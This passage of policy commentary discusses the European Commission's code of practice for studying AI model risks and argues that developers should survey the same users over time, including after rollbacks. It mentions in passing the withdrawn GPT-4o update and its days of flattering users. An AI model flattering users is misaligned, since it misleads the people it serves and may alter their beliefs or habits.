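The European Commission's code suggests methods for studying risks, such as supporting independent research and conducting surveys and interviews about a model's effects on people, including vulnerable groups. But developers can choose from these examples, which don't require them to follow the same users over time.

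Such monitoring would also be useful after a rollback, because restoring an earlier model doesn't restore its users' earlier beliefs or habits. If OpenAI had surveyed the same people before the GPT-4o update, while it was live, and a month after its withdrawal, it could have learned whether a few days of flattery had any lasting effect on them.
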